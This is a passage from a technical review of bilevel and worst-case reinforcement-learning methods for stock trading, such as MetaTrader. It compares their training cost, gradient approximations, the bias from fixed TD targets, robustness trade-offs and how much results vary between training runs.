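On one RTX 3090 graphics card, StockFormer trained in 28 minutes 2 seconds and MetaTrader in 37 minutes 27 seconds. MetaTrader takes 35,000 training steps, so each step lasted 64 milliseconds on average. Once trained, the two systems took almost the same time to process a sequence, 19.03 and 19.06 milliseconds, because MetaTrader's extra computation happens only in training.

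The rise is most likely small because the part of the model that needs the most computation is not trained at this stage. Both systems summarise the market with the same pretrained networks, which Yuan and colleagues keep fixed while the actor and critics train. A program can therefore summarise each market state once and store the result. MetaTrader samples about 36 million transitions over a full training run, and summarising them one by one, at 19 milliseconds each, would take 190 hours.

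The actor and critics are also small, with 256 channels per layer. A graphics card can often run 1,024 transitions through such a network in little more time than 32, so the number of calculations does not reliably predict running time.

Both systems also do some of the same work, such as loading data, so total training time rises by a smaller percentage than the time spent on network updates. If updates take up a share $f$ of StockFormer's training time and the new method makes them take $m$ times as long, total time rises by a fraction $f(m-1)$. A rise of 34% could mean that updates took 1% of the original time and now take 35 times as long, or that they took 17% and now take three times as long. Yuan and colleagues do not break down the training time or give StockFormer's batch size or number of steps for this test.

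The saving depends on keeping the market networks fixed. If they trained with the actor and critics, the program would have to summarise the recorded day and its three altered versions again whenever the networks changed, and differentiate the trial steps through much larger networks.

The extra nine minutes hardly matter for daily trading. The 5,000 steps of yearly finetuning would take a little over five minutes at the average speed. Yuan and colleagues consider the delay of 19 milliseconds per sequence a limitation for high-frequency trading, but bilevel training does not affect this delay.

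### Ensembles, adversarial splits and neighbour search

Critic ensembles estimate the worst case using extra networks, each of which needs training. The next table compares the computation in one ordinary critic update, measured in forward passes per transition. A backward pass counts as two forward passes, all networks are assumed to be the same size, and the actor's update is excluded.

| Method | Evaluations of next actions and values | Critics to train | Total cost |
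|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, two critics | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Four next days, two critics | 12 | 2 | 18 |
| Five critics | 6 | 5 | 21 |
| Ten critics | 11 | 10 | 41 |
| 500 critics | 501 | 500 | 2,001 |

MetaTrader's worst-case target therefore takes slightly less computation than the five-critic ensemble that Yuan and colleagues compared it with, if the altered market states are already stored. The last row is the ensemble size that An and colleagues needed on one hopping-robot dataset, which explains the appeal of EDAC's smaller ensembles. EDAC compares the gradients of every pair of critics, and 50 critics make 1,225 pairs. But if the gradients $u_k$ have length 1, the sum of all pairwise inner products is $\tfrac12(\|\sum_k u_k\|^2-N)$, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of critics $N$.

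Adversarial data splitting uses one training batch and one held-out batch per update, so it avoids MetaTrader's large number of pairs. Wang and colleagues cluster the data once, before training. They timed one pass of training on a running-robot dataset with and without their method, and describe the increase in time as minimal.

The search for a hard split can still use a lot of memory. Each record's score includes the inner product of its gradient with the average training gradient. For a network with a million parameters, storing separate gradients for 1,000 records takes 4 gigabytes. A program can avoid storing them by calculating how quickly each record's loss changes in the direction of the average gradient, which gives the same inner products in one pass. Wang and colleagues allow ten rounds for each search, but it typically settles within two or three, so stopping early would save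 most of the repeated ranking.

The neighbour search used by Gao and colleagues needs to run only once, because an offline dataset never changes. Comparing each of 999,000 recorded states with every other one takes about a trillion comparisons, but the vector-search library Faiss speeds this up. Setting up the spatial version took 15 seconds and 2,054 megabytes of graphics memory, compared with 9 seconds and no graphics memory for the temporal version.

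A million training steps of the offline method ANQ then took 7.4 hours with spatial neighbours and 7.1 hours with temporal ones. The temporal version used 456 megabytes of memory during training, the same as ANQ alone, while the spatial version used 816. Each step of the temporal version took about 26 milliseconds. MetaTrader took 64 milliseconds per step on the same model of graphics card, but the tasks and networks differ.

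### Cheaper outer gradients

The first-order approximation, which drops the Hessian factor, would save about 6% of the gradient calculations in MetaTrader's first stage and half of those in the second. The approximation would hardly change the result with plain gradient descent at MetaTrader's tiny inner learning rate.

Evaluating each trial step on one other batch would save far more in the first stage, reducing the total from 35,840 to 4,096. It would also remove the unwanted pairs of a batch with itself. The outer gradient would become noisier if the temporary networks differed much from one another, but after a tiny trial step they are nearly identical, so the 1,024 pairs contain little more information than the 32 batches.

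Memory-saving differentiation matters more when there are many inner steps. With 100 steps, a program could store every tenth set of parameters and recalculate the others as needed. It would hold about 20 sets at a time instead of 100 and still give the exact gradient, but it would need roughly one more run through the inner steps. MetaTrader takes only one inner step, so this would save little memory. Mitchell and colleagues likewise limit MACAW to one or a few inner steps, and they note that such methods usually take so few to save computation and memory.

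A different approach removes the Hessian from problems in which the outer level sets the reward and the inner level trains a policy to its optimum. The exact outer gradient must account for how the best policy changes with the reward, and the usual formula for this requires inverting the Hessian. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, use the fact that the best policy has a known form when the objective includes an entropy term with temperature $\lambda$:

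$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\lambda}\Big),\qquad \nabla_x\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\nabla_xQ(s,a)-\nabla_xV(s)}{\lambda},$$

where $x$ stands for the parameters of the reward. The two gradients on the right satisfy a Bellman equation of their own, with $\nabla_x r$ in place of the reward. The program can therefore learn them in the same way as ordinary values.

In their example, a policy network with 2.6 million parameters has a Hessian with about 7 trillion entries. Storing it at four bytes per entry would take 27 terabytes, and their graphics card had 11 gigabytes. Hessian-vector products would avoid storing the matrix, but each outer step would need several. The new method needs only a backward pass through an ensemble of reward networks with about 130,000 parameters each.

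If the policy network cannot represent the ideal policy, the method has an error that more data cannot remove. The proof also assumes that training gets close to the inner optimum. Under these conditions, halving the allowed error (measured by the squared outer gradient) takes about four times as many samples, compared with eight times for the best earlier method. In tests on two simulated robots, the new method earned more reward than that earlier method over five runs. Saxena and colleagues set the temperature to 100, which divides the term for the policy's response by 100. They did not test how much that term contributed.

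MetaTrader would gain little from this because its outer gradient doesn't invert the Hessian and its inner level takes only one step. The method suits the kind of reward shaping that Usaratniwart and colleagues studied. Both methods collect new experience, so an offline version would need a way to replay policies on stored data.

### Targets that move between trial steps

MetaTrader holds the TD targets fixed while it differentiates the trial step. This keeps the gradient simple but overstates how well the step works. Suppose a critic has one parameter and gives every state the same value. Every reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the true value is 10. If the critic and its target network both start at 5, the target is $1+0.9\times5=5.5$ and the error is 0.5.

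A trial step with an inner rate of 0.1 moves the critic to 5.05 and reduces the error by 10%, to 0.45. Once the target network is updated to match the critic, the target rises to 5.545 and the error is 0.495, so the real improvement is only 1%. The measured improvement is larger than the real one by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. The outer step therefore favours parameters that quickly fit the current targets, which may still be far from the true values.

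More inner steps would give a more accurate estimate but take more computation. A reward 50 days ahead needs at least 50 TD updates, one for each day, to affect the current day's value estimate. The target network slows this further. If it moves 0.5% of the remaining distance towards a fixed critic at each step, it covers only 22% of the original distance in 50 steps.

MACAW avoids the problem by training its critic on recorded sums of rewards, which stay the same as the critic learns. However, these sums describe the recorded behaviour instead of the new policy, and they are noisy. In the earlier stock example, the discounted sum of daily returns had a standard deviation of about 7%. A small trader could get sums for the current policy by replaying it on stored prices and adding up the rewards. Nobody appears to have tried this with MetaTrader, and it would not reduce the noise.

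Mitchell and colleagues also changed the networks to allow richer weight changes in a single trial step. In an ordinary layer, a gradient step on one record changes the weight matrix only by the product of one column and one row. MACAW instead generates each weight matrix from a short list of numbers and adjusts that list in the trial step. This made learning faster and more stable in their tests, but it requires many more parameters. For example, generating a $256\times256$ matrix from 32 numbers takes about 2.1 million weights instead of 65,536.

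The convergence proof for adversarial splitting shows that the gradient of the outer loss shrinks to zero. It treats the loss as a fixed, smooth function, although TD targets change during training, and it requires learning rates that shrink over time. It also assumes that random sampling makes the training gradient correct on average. But adversarial splitting deliberately moves the hardest records out of the training set, so the proof fits random splits better than adversarial ones.

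### Bias and noise in the outer gradient

Small batches bias the outer gradient relative to its value after a trial step on all the data, because the Hessian and the temporary parameters come from the same batch and their errors do not cancel. In the earlier one-parameter example, the training loss had a curvature of 1 and the outer gradient was −1.71. If half of the batches had a curvature of 0 and half had a curvature of 2, their outer gradients would be −2 and −1.44, which average −1.72. The bias here is 0.01 in size, and it grows with the square of the inner learning rate. At a rate of 0.5, the correct value is −0.75 and the average is −1.

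A small inner rate removes most of the bias, but random noise can then be much larger than the effect of the trial step. At MetaTrader's rate of 0.00001, the trial step changes the outer gradient in this example by 0.00003. If the gradients of single records have a standard deviation of 1, their average over 1,024 records has a standard error of 0.031, about 1,000 times the trial step's effect. The total effect grows in proportion to the number of updates and the total noise in proportion to its square root, so the two would become equal after about a million updates, whereas MetaTrader's first stage has 30,000. An adaptive optimiser in the inner step could make the effect much larger.

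Wang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they varied the inner rate on a hopping-robot dataset. A small rate limited the benefit of the bilevel update, and they suggest that a large one can stop the update from reducing the training loss.

### Worst-case training can settle on poor policies

Even with exact gradients, a worst-case objective can be hard to optimise. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots online to withstand an attacker that slightly alters the observed state. They considered only alterations that leave the best action unchanged, so in theory the same policy is best with and without the attacker. Training against the strongest attacker nevertheless cut returns without an attacker by 32% to 72%.

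They attribute this to the path of training. The strongest attacker greatly lowers the value of fragile policies but hardly affects robust ones, which leaves regions of low worst-case value between the robust policies. Gradient ascent can then stop at a robust policy with a low return because every small change lowers the worst-case value. In an example with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended at such a point.

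The proposed remedy, BARPO, uses a weaker attacker, which looks for the alteration that most changes the policy's choice of action rather than the one that most lowers its return, and also mixes in some ordinary training. The table shows returns under normal conditions and under the most damaging of six attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary training: normal / attacked | Strongest attacker: normal / attacked | BARPO: normal / attacked |
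|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walking | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| Running | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Four-legged | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Even without ordinary training, training against the weaker attacker raises normal returns by 75% to 156% compared with training against the strongest one. Li and colleagues omit the second-order terms in the outer step, so these gains do not depend on an exact bilevel gradient.

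MetaTrader could get stuck in a similar way if its actor moved everything into cash, because no small purchase would improve the worst-case return in the earlier example with one recorded and one inverted day. But inverting the market changes the best action, unlike the alterations in Li and colleagues' study, so MetaTrader would still lose some normal returns even if training always found the best worst-case policy.

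### How much results vary between runs

Yuan and colleagues observed that reinforcement-learning methods, including their own, vary more between training runs than forecasting models such as FactorVAE. They plan to try regularisation and better ways of setting the initial parameters. Their main table gives no spread for the forecasting models, so it doesn't show how large the difference is. Among the reinforcement-learning methods in the table, MetaTrader had one of the lowest standard deviations between runs, measured as a percentage of average return in the standard test.

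| Method | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| MetaTrader | 5% | 6% |
| FinRL-SAC | 6% | 14% |
| StockFormer | 8% | 7% |
| IQL | 10% | 10% |
| CQL | 11% | 16% |
| SARL | 13% | 19% |

If the results are roughly normally distributed, a single MetaTrader run would beat a single StockFormer run about 95% of the time in China and almost always in the United States when both are tested on the same three years of prices. The bilevel update in the finetuning stage had little effect on the spread of returns. With yearly finetuning, the standard deviation of the return in China was 0.03 with or without the update. In the United States, it was 0.03 with the update and 0.04 without it.

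An investor could remove some of this variation by training ten models and giving each a tenth of the money. This would cut the standard deviation of the return in China from 0.07 to about 0.02. Training all ten would take only a little over six hours on one graphics card.

Wang and colleagues report that adversarial splitting made some methods steadier, but compared with the base methods, the standard deviation fell in 13 of 27 combinations of method and dataset and rose in 14. The largest improvements came where the base method had been very unsteady. For CQL on one walking-robot dataset, for example, the standard deviation fell from 17.9 to 1.1. Among the increases, TD3+BC on hopper-medium went from 3.4 to 13.0. Some of the base scores come from other papers, so differences in set-up may affect these comparisons.

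The comparison with random splits is fairer and much more consistent. Adversarial splits had the smaller standard deviation in 25 of the 27 combinations and tied in one. With five runs, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a third, but errors of that size would be unlikely to produce such a consistent difference. Wang and colleagues attribute the greater stability to looser limits on unrecorded actions, but both versions have those limits, so the choice of held-out data probably contributes as well.
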